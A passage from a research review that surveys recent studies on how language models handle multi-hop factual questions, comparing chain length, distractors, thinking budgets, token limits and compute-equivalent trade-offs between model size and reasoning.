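| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.34 | 87.84 | 85.12 | 82.45 | 96.20 |
| GPT-4o | 90.12 | 84.25 | 81.34 | 78.47 | 94.90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.12 | 73.88 | 71.02 | 68.11 | 93.60 |

The reasoning models o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about 10 points between one-hop and four-hop questions. When given only the necessary paragraphs, o1 lost just 1.1 points over the same range, though the team had discarded every question that any model got wrong in that setting. The decline seems to come mostly from having to find four paragraphs in a long text instead of one, and less from chaining the facts.

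Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, tried to separate these effects statistically, using 6,550 questions about texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. They define depth as the longest sequence of steps in which each depends on the one before. Looking up the release years of two films and comparing them has a depth of two, because the lookups can happen in either order. The table shows how much the average score of four recent models changed when a property went from its 25th to its 75th percentile within a task, with the others held fixed:

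| Property | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|
| Reasoning depth | −1.60 |
| Length of the text | −1.66 |
| Share of the text that is needed | −2.14 |
| How widely the needed parts are scattered | −1.10 |

Depth still matters after accounting for the amount of text and evidence, but its effect is no larger than theirs. The effect of depth may be underestimated, since the two language models that assigned depths agreed on only 65.6% of questions, and random errors in a measure usually weaken its apparent effect. The estimated loss from greater depth was 2.78 points for Qwen3.5-4B and 0.66 for Qwen3.8-27B. This fits with larger models coping better with longer chains, but the two Qwen models also belong to different generations. These results are correlations, so they can't show the effect of lengthening the chain alone.

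### Distractors and question types

Distractors increase with the number of hops in Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026), *CRiT-QA*. The team replaced the facts behind MuSiQue questions with invented ones and added false chains that branch off at each hop. A two-hop question has two false chains and a four-hop question has four. If every step after a branch gets its own paragraph, that means 3 distractor paragraphs at two hops and 10 at four. The exact-match scores fell as follows:

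| Model | 2 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.89 | 40.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.52 | 31.11 |
| GPT-4o | 43.84 | 31.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.80 | 12.84 |

It isn't possible to say how much of each fall comes from the extra distractors, because Yun and colleagues don't break down their comparison with and without distractors by number of hops. Over all questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 50.86% without distractors. They report its score with distractors as 47.74% in that comparison but 44.27% in their main results, so the distractors lowered the score by either about 3 or nearly 7 points.

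Hop count can also correlate with question type. In *CrossModalQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about text and images, models did worse on three-hop questions than on two-hop or four-hop ones. This is likely because the hardest type, which involves sets of images, usually takes three hops.

Output limits could also lower accuracy on longer chains, which can take more tokens to write out. *LooGLE v2* (2025), a test on long documents, allowed 512 tokens per answer. The reasoning model QwQ-32B averaged 24.4%, compared with 35.0% for Qwen2.5-32B, which has the same number of parameters. Some of this gap may well come from reasoning that hit the limit before reaching an answer.

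### Needless hops

A model can also fail by taking more steps than it needs. Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025), in *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, read 1,080 answers from six reasoning models to questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, with the documents supplied. They counted each new document that a model used as a hop, and sorted the answers into seven categories:

- the right number of hops, all correct
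- the right number of hops, some wrong
- too few hops, all correct
- too few hops, some wrong
- irrelevant hops after the necessary ones
- irrelevant hops before or among the necessary ones
- a misreading of the question

Unnecessary hops were the most persistent error. They did more harm early in a trace than at the end, by which point the model had already done the necessary reasoning.

Among the study's models distilled from R1, the version based on Llama 8B reasoned fully correctly on 53% of two-hop questions, 16% of three-hop questions and 9% of four-hop questions. The 70-billion-parameter version's results were much steadier. On four-hop questions, 73% of answers from the distilled Qwen 7B included irrelevant hops early on, compared with 45% for both the distilled Qwen 14B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

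These percentages appear to rest on only 30 two-hop, 19 three-hop and 11 four-hop questions, the counts that fit both the percentages and the total of 60 MuSiQue questions implied by another table. The difference between 73% and 45% would then be 8 of the 11 four-hop questions against 5, which could easily be chance. The decline in the 8-billion-parameter model is more believable, because the model would have reasoned correctly on 16 of the 30 two-hop questions but only 4 of the 30 longer ones.

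Size therefore seems to help even among reasoning models, as it did in the running-total test. But the larger models still made many needless hops on HotpotQA and MuSiQue.

Some of these extra hops may be useful. This scheme counts it as an error when a model opens another document to rule out a distractor, even if the check was sensible. On MuSiQue, R1 answered most questions correctly even though its hops often didn't match the expected ones. The study also includes no models without thinking, so it can't show whether thinking causes needless hops.

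The results by question type also suggest not relying on hop counts. Models reasoned fully correctly on 94% to 100% of questions such as whether the directors of two films come from the same country. Each of these questions requires four documents, but it consists of two short chains and a comparison. MuSiQue's four-hop questions were far harder for most of the models.

### Does thinking help more on longer chains?

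A gap between two models that widens as chains get longer doesn't by itself show that thinking has a special effect on long chains. If thinking raises accuracy per step from 90% to 95%, the formula gives a gain of 9 percentage points over two steps, 16 over four, 25 over ten and 11 over forty. The gain first grows and then shrinks, although the improvement per step stays the same.

The advantage of written reasoning over answering immediately grows as problems get longer. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that wrote no steps solved 45.5% of maths problems with one equation and 15.4% of those with seven or more. With a standard chain of thought, its accuracy stayed between 82% and 88%, so the gain rose from about 40 points to about 70.

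The evidence is weaker when both models can write steps. In the double-gate study, thinking helped Qwen3-8B much more at depth 8 than at depth 4. On the Chinese questions, the gain from thinking grew between three and six hops for Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B but fell slightly for the other two Qwen3 models. R1's lead over V3 barely changed.

Comparisons between different models also don't establish whether reasoning helps more as the chain gets longer. On the novels, o1's lead over GPT-4o grew from 2.4 points at one hop to 3.7 at four, a change that could easily be due to chance. In *CRiT-QA*, Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over GPT-4o grew from 1 point to 9, but the number of distractors grew too.

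*PhantomWiki* (2025) comes closer to isolating chain length, because it varies the number of steps while keeping the text the same. It uses questions about invented people, such as who is the nephew of a friend of someone with a given hobby. With articles on 50 people in the prompt and no worked examples, the scores of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B fell sharply as the number of steps increased, while the scores of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 fell more gradually. But adding examples of step-by-step reasoning to the prompt raised GPT-4o's average F1 from 27 to 51, close to the distilled model's 52.

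The distilled model lost its advantage when the text grew. With articles on 500 people, its score with worked examples fell to 20, while GPT-4o's fell only to 41. The researchers capped every response at 4,096 tokens, which may have hurt the reasoning model most, but they used the same cap with the shorter text. A model that handles many steps well in a short text can evidently still do badly when it has to find those steps in a long one.

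## How much thinking helps, and at what computing cost

On factual questions, turning thinking on often helps a good deal, but the gains from making a model think for longer usually level off after one or two thousand tokens. Those tokens also use computation that could have gone into running a larger model. Whether reading (b) is true, that thinking helps more than a stated multiple of size, can therefore depend on whether the two models use the same amount of computation.

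### Turning thinking on

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested six models with thinking off and then on at a low setting. The models had to answer 800 SimpleQA questions and all 824 FRAMES questions from memory. These are the percentages with thinking off and then on, and the remaining questions are ones the model declined to answer:

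| Model | SimpleQA, right | SimpleQA, wrong | FRAMES, right | FRAMES, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 → 41.4 | 24.5 → 14.9 | 14.6 → 64.9 | 10.4 → 15.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 → 22.1 | 82.4 → 40.6 | 22.0 → 47.1 | 61.9 → 30.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 → 22.4 | 29.1 → 48.1 | 16.9 → 32.8 | 25.1 → 25.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 → 25.9 | 37.5 → 46.3 | 50.4 → 52.8 | 42.0 → 37.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 → 3.3 | 77.1 → 30.0 | 8.3 → 17.0 | 64.3 → 37.4 |
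| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 → 3.4 | 48.6 → 33.1 | 8.6 → 18.3 | 37.0 → 34.1 |

All six models got more FRAMES questions right with thinking on, which supports reading (a), that thinking helps at a fixed model size. Five of them gained more on FRAMES than on SimpleQA. GPT-5 gained 50 points on FRAMES, partly because it answered more questions, having declined 75% of them with thinking off. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted also rose, from 58% to 81%.

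Qwen3-8B with thinking got about twice as many FRAMES questions right as Qwen3-14B without it. That supports reading (b) when the larger model has just under twice as many parameters. Kim and colleagues found the opposite with Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, but their non-thinking models had to reason step by step, while the prompt in the FRAMES comparison asked only for an answer. Much of the 8-billion-parameter model's advantage on FRAMES may therefore come from writing out any reasoning steps at all.

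Thinking didn't help either Qwen3 model on SimpleQA, where both got fewer than 5% of the questions right with or without it. Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, tested 14 open-weight models and found negligible gains on simple factual tasks. Across all the simple tasks, thinking made responses 5 to 20 times longer. They conclude that thinking is useful only for questions of middling difficulty, but their results on date arithmetic don't show a difficulty above which it stops helping. The largest Qwen3 model gained 4 points on the easiest level (95.9% to 99.4%) and 37 points on the hardest (8.7% to 45.4%).

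### Making it longer

In their main experiment, Zhao and colleagues varied how long 14 reasoning models thought. For closed models, they changed the reasoning effort setting or token budget. For the Qwen3 and R1-distilled models, they added the word "Wait" up to 12 times when the model would otherwise have stopped thinking. They also added a third dataset, FACTS Parametric, whose questions reflect what people commonly want to know.

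Accuracy mostly levelled off early as models reasoned for longer. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, with almost no change in accuracy. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained 3 to 5 points on FRAMES between low and medium effort, but nothing more at high effort. The two Gemini 2.5 models gained over 6 points on SimpleQA as their reasoning budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but nothing more at 2,048. Some of that gain came from giving the models enough tokens to finish.

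Wrong answers often became more common with longer thinking, because models attempted questions they had previously declined. When gpt-oss-20b went from low to high effort on SimpleQA, its share of wrong answers rose by 25 percentage points, and 95% of the new wrong answers were to questions it had declined at low effort. Grok-3 mini gave fewer wrong answers after longer thinking, but for 93% of the SimpleQA questions it stopped getting wrong, it declined to answer instead of answering correctly.

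The team sees signs of confirmation bias in the traces. In one, gpt-oss-20b first guesses that AAAI, an AI society, honoured a researcher "maybe in 2005", then invents supporting details and describes itself as "fairly sure". They also report that wrong answers first appear 17% of the way through a trace at high effort, compared with 46% at low effort. This is weak evidence that the model settles on an answer sooner at high effort, because those traces are more than eight times as long and the wrong answer appears after about three times as many tokens.

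On multiple-choice tests in science, medicine and maths, Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, also found that turning thinking on matters more than raising the token budget. GPT-5.4 scored 61.2% with thinking off, 73.4% with a budget of 1,024 tokens and 73.9% with 8,192. Claude Sonnet 4 was an exception. It scored 68.1% both with thinking off and with 1,024 tokens, and gained 2.1 points with 8,192.

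Models that use more tokens don't reliably give better answers than models that use fewer. *ListQA* (2026) reports that thinking improved every model on questions that ask for lists of facts, but the models that used the most extra tokens didn't necessarily improve the most. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues) found that DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored within 3 points of each other on a 2025 maths competition, although R1 used at least five times as many tokens.

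### Why thinking can't add missing facts

Zhao and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why longer thinking can't keep improving factual accuracy. Suppose a question has m possible answers, all equally likely to anyone who hasn't learned the fact. Let A be the correct answer, W the trained weights, T everything the model writes while thinking, and R its final response. The argument has three steps:

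1. Without search, the model produces T from the question and its weights, and then R from T. The correct answer can therefore affect the response only through the weights: A → W → T → R.
2. Such a chain can lose information about A but never add any. This is the data-processing inequality, I(A; R) ≤ I(A; T) ≤ I(A; W), where I is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another.
3. Another standard result, Fano's inequality, converts this limit into a minimum error rate:

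error rate ≥ 1 − (I(A; W) + 1) / log₂ m

With 1,024 possible answers, log₂ m is 10. If the weights contain no information about the fact, the model must be wrong at least 90% of the time, however long it reasons. This bound is loose, since pure guessing would be wrong 99.9% of the time. If the weights contain 3 bits about the fact, the bound falls to 60%.

Thinking could still improve recall within this limit. A quick answer may leave out much of what the weights contain, and thinking can recover some of it, as it seems to on single-hop questions. Thinking could also improve chaining. One FRAMES question asks which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Pablo Picasso died. If the weights contain the year of his death and the albums' release dates, the model has enough information to work out the answer, even if no training text connected the two.

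The theorem can't explain why a particular model levels off, because nobody has measured I(A; W) for a real model. GPT-5 might stop improving because it lacks the remaining facts, or because it makes poor use of the extra tokens.

An experiment with search is consistent with the theory but is not a strong test of it. The team gave GPT-5 mini 200 questions about obscure facts, with and without a search tool. With search, more thinking raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

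### One long attempt or several shorter ones

Forcing a model to keep reasoning past the point where it would stop can eventually lower its accuracy. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, repeatedly added "Wait" to the traces of three R1-distilled models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. On school maths problems, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as its traces grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000 tokens.

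Their explanation is that extra thinking makes the answers more varied. They use a simplified model in which both the answers and the reward for them follow bell curves:

expected reward = exp(−d² / 2v) / √(2πv)

Here d is the distance between the centres of the two curves, and v is the sum of their variances. The expected reward is highest when v equals d². Suppose d is 3 and the reward curve has a variance of 1. Raising the variance of the answers from 1 to 8 multiplies the expected reward by 2.7, because more answers land near the right one. Raising it further to 50 cuts the expected reward by 37%, because the answers are spread too thinly.

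Consistent with this, the entropy of the smallest model's answers (a measure of how varied they are) rose from 0.23 to 2.79 on the same maths problems as the traces grew from 385 to about 6,100 tokens. Ghosal and colleagues therefore call the early gains an illusion, but the extra correct answers are real whatever caused them. Entropy would also rise if the model were correcting some mistakes and introducing others, so the correlation doesn't establish the cause.

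Dividing the same 16,000-token budget among several independent attempts and taking the most common answer raised the smallest model's accuracy by 10.1 points over a single ordinary trace. One long forced trace lowered it by 11.8 points. The comparison somewhat favors parallel attempts, because a model not forced to continue would have stopped long before 16,000 tokens.

Voting helps much less on factual questions. Zhao and colleagues ran five models up to 15 times per question. On SimpleQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 4 points, while GPT-5 mini and a distilled 14-billion-parameter model gained about 1. Wrong answers became less common in all five models, mostly because "I don't know" won the vote instead.

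### Counting the computation

For a dense model, a common estimate of the arithmetic needed to write text is:

computation ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025) applies the same rule to thinking tokens. By this estimate, a 7-billion-parameter model writing 4,000 tokens uses as much computation as a 70-billion-parameter model writing 400, at 5.6 × 10¹³ operations each. For a mixture-of-experts model, only the active parameters count. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 3 billion of these, so it could write about 9,300 tokens with the same amount of computation.

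On FRAMES, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 994 reasoning tokens, which by the rule took as much computation as 568 tokens from the 14-billion-parameter model. Without thinking, the larger model presumably wrote far fewer than 568 tokens, so the smaller model with thinking scored higher but used much more computation. With thinking on in both, the larger model used about 30% more computation and scored 1.3 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance.

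The estimate leaves out several costs:

- Attention: each new token draws on all the earlier ones, so later tokens cost more. Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*, give a formula for this. For a typical 7-billion-parameter model with 32 layers and 4,096 values in its internal state, attention adds about 8% to the cost of a 4,000-token trace and 60% to that of a 32,000-token one.
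- Memory traffic: the chip has to read the active weights from memory for each token, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. A mixture-of-experts model also has to keep all its experts in memory.
- Waiting time: a model writes its tokens one after another, so 4,000 tokens take many more steps than 400. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, found that parallel attempts could reach the same accuracy on maths problems up to 1.6 times faster than one long trace, even though the long trace used tokens more efficiently.
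- Training: a larger model costs more to train, and teaching a model to reason has a cost of its own.

Prices are an imperfect substitute for these measurements, because companies also set them for commercial reasons. But users do pay for thinking. *Exstill* (2026) notes that OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output.

### A larger model or more thinking

Charlie Snell and colleagues tested how far extra test-time compute can replace size in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), and they included the cost of training. They estimated training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens, and the cost of use as 2 × parameters × generated tokens. If a larger model has M times as many parameters and the same training data, a small model with the same total budget can multiply its generation by:

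M + 3 × (M − 1) × (training tokens / generated tokens)

The larger model had about 14 times as many parameters as the small one. The more people use a model, the less extra computation the small one can use on each answer while matching the larger one's total computation. If people generate only 0.16 tokens in the model's lifetime for each training token, the small model can use about 258 times its usual computation on each answer. If they generate 22 tokens for each training token, it can use only about 16 times its usual computation.

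The small model improved by revising its answers or by searching among candidates with help from a scoring model. It usually did better than the larger model on easy and medium maths problems or when usage was low, but usually did worse on the hardest problems or when usage was high. These results predate most trained reasoning models.

In a later maths study, *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), a 1-billion-parameter model with an optimised search beat a 405-billion-parameter one on a standard set of problems. There is little reason to expect the same on closed-book multi-hop questions, where a small model may lack the facts. A larger model can also be the better use of computing. *Rethinking Model Efficiency* (2026) reports that a large model giving short answers can perform about as well as a small one that reasons first.

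### Reasoning training as pretraining compute

Almost a year after OpenAI released o1, the research group Epoch AI estimated how many times more pretraining compute an ordinary model would have needed to match a reasoning model. They call this multiple the compute-equivalent gain, and use it to measure the benefit of reasoning training. To calculate it, they fitted an S-shaped curve relating pretraining compute to test scores within a model family, read off the compute that would produce the reasoning model's score, and divided it by the compute the ordinary model had used.

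For o1 and GPT-4o, this gave a multiple of about 9 on GPQA Diamond, the test of scientific reasoning. Across several maths and science tests and pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. If the developer increases parameters and training data in equal proportion, a tenfold increase in pretraining compute produces a model only about 3.2 times as large (√10).

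Epoch AI describes these estimates as highly uncertain. The group had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from, and had few data points for each curve. The estimates also combine the effect of training with the effect of writing more tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens with extended thinking as without it, and Epoch AI attributes roughly half the gain to this. None of the tests behind the estimates measures how well models chain facts from memory.

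According to a footnote in the same analysis, DeepSeek-V3 learned partly from the outputs of an earlier version of R1. V3 therefore had some reasoning training, which may help explain why it did almost as well as R1 on the Chinese multi-hop questions.

### The most accurate model for a given cost

Prucs and colleagues plotted accuracy against computation per question for 19 open-weight models on five maths and science tests to find the Pareto frontier, the models for which no alternative is both more accurate and uses less computation. Some models with 1 to 8 billion parameters matched models with 30 billion or more by writing longer reasoning traces, and still used less computation. Beyond a certain point, which came later on harder tests, extra computation improved accuracy little. Almost all the models used more computation on wrong answers than on right ones.

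This supports reading (b) in maths, even after accounting for the computation used for thinking. But the models came from different developers and years, so some small models may have scored higher than larger ones because they were better trained.

Mixture-of-experts models did especially well because they can write long traces with little compute. Preet and colleagues found a similar advantage when models answered without thinking. Llama 4 Maverick beat Llama 3.1 405B by 10 points, with 17 billion active parameters per token instead of 405 billion. The researchers present this as evidence that parameter count doesn't predict accuracy, but the two models have almost the same number of total parameters.

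### Equal token budgets on multi-hop questions

The most relevant study gave reasoning models the same token budgets on two multi-hop datasets. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, used FRAMES and the four-hop questions from MuSiQue, apparently without supplying documents. These are the percentages correct for a single model working alone, by the maximum number of thinking tokens:

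| Model and dataset | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, FRAMES | 19.1 | 24.0 | 25.2 | 25.0 | 26.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B, FRAMES | 36.5 | 42.7 | 44.8 | 45.4 | 45.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, FRAMES | 33.3 | 48.7 | 55.1 | 53.2 | 54.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, FRAMES | 36.8 | 60.0 | 68.0 | 70.0 | 69.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, MuSiQue | 20.0 | 25.0 | 26.0 | 27.1 | 27.1 |
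| R1-Distill-Llama-70B, MuSiQue | 29.4 | 38.3 | 40.7 | 41.8 | 41.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, MuSiQue | 26.3 | 34.0 | 33.1 | 33.4 | 33.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MuSiQue | 30.8 | 39.1 | 41.3 | 41.2 | 42.8 |

Nearly all the improvement came within the first 1,000 or 2,000 tokens, largely because the models stopped thinking on their own. With a limit of 10,000 tokens, R1-Distill-Llama-70B used an average of only 960 on FRAMES and 724 on MuSiQue. The flat part of the curve therefore doesn't show how much 10,000 tokens of thinking would help.

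The study mainly compared a single model with several agents sharing the same budget. The single model usually did at least as well. One alternative made several independent attempts and had a judge choose between them. Averaged over all the models and both datasets, it scored 33.3% with 1,000 tokens, against 41.8% for the single model, and matched the single model only at 10,000. The advantage of parallel attempts in maths evidently doesn't carry over to these questions.

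Tran and Kiela matched tokens rather than computation, but their figures allow a rough comparison between models using similar amounts of computation. On MuSiQue, Qwen3-30B-A3B used an average of 1,462 tokens, or about 0.9 × 10¹³ operations, under the highest limit, which did not cut its reasoning short. R1-Distill-Llama-70B used about 1.4 × 10¹³ operations when limited to 100 tokens, too few for a useful trace. The larger model scored 29.4% and the smaller one 27.1%. On FRAMES, the larger model led by 10 points (36.5% to 26.3%).

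This comparison does not support reading (b) when computation is equal, but it is a weak test because the two models come from different families, and the Llama model may simply store more of the facts. A better test would compare dense models from one family, using the same amount of computation per question for each.

### Unfinished traces, refusals and ignored limits

A token limit can make a thinking model look bad at reasoning when it merely ran out of room. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, gave Qwen3-8B school maths problems with a limit of 512 tokens for the reasoning and answer together. It scored 93.1% with thinking off and 56.9% with thinking on. Only 37.4% of the thinking responses finished, but 99.0% of those were right. The score splits into two parts:

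accuracy = share finished × accuracy when finished + share cut off × accuracy when cut off

0.569 = 0.374 × 0.990 + 0.626 × 0.318

The 99% figure is probably too optimistic for the remaining problems, because models tend to finish the easy ones first. Thinking did catch up when the limit was 2,048 tokens. A token limit can also create a false effect of model size. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote longer traces and finished only 0.7% of them within 512 tokens, so it scored 18.4% with thinking, compared with 95.5% without. Researchers should report how many responses finished and repeat the test with a higher limit if many did not.

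When a model's reasoning is cut off, its answer can also look cautious. With 256 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash ran out before it finished reasoning about the size of a bail bond, and answered that it didn't know. With 512 tokens, it finished reasoning and gave a wrong figure.

Instructions about when to decline can change scores more than thinking does. Zhao and colleagues told most models to answer only if they were sure. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined more than 80% of the questions under this instruction, so they removed it for those two models, which makes their scores hard to compare with the others. Qwen3-8B gave wrong answers to over 90% of SimpleQA questions without the instruction, compared with 30% with the instruction and thinking on. Reporting right, wrong and declined answers separately, with and without the instruction, would show whether a gain comes from better answers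 or from more attempts.

The reasoning budget a researcher requests may have little effect on how much a model thinks. Preet and colleagues found that GPT-5 still reasoned on 18.2% of questions when they requested no reasoning, and reasoning can't be turned off in Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they allowed 8,192 tokens, models used only 7% to 20% of them on average. Raising the budget eightfold added 342 to 788 tokens per question, so the small gains in accuracy are weak evidence about the effect of thinking eight times as long.

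Reported token counts may be unreliable. In tests by Tran and Kiela, Google's interface reported an average of 1,687 thinking tokens for Gemini 2.5 Flash on MuSiQue with a limit of 10,000, but the visible reasoning came to only about 359. Tran and Kiela suspect that the interface counts steps it doesn't show. The visible text could also be a summary of a longer trace, in which case the reported count might be correct. Outsiders can't check either explanation, so precise comparisons at equal compute are possible only with open-weight models.
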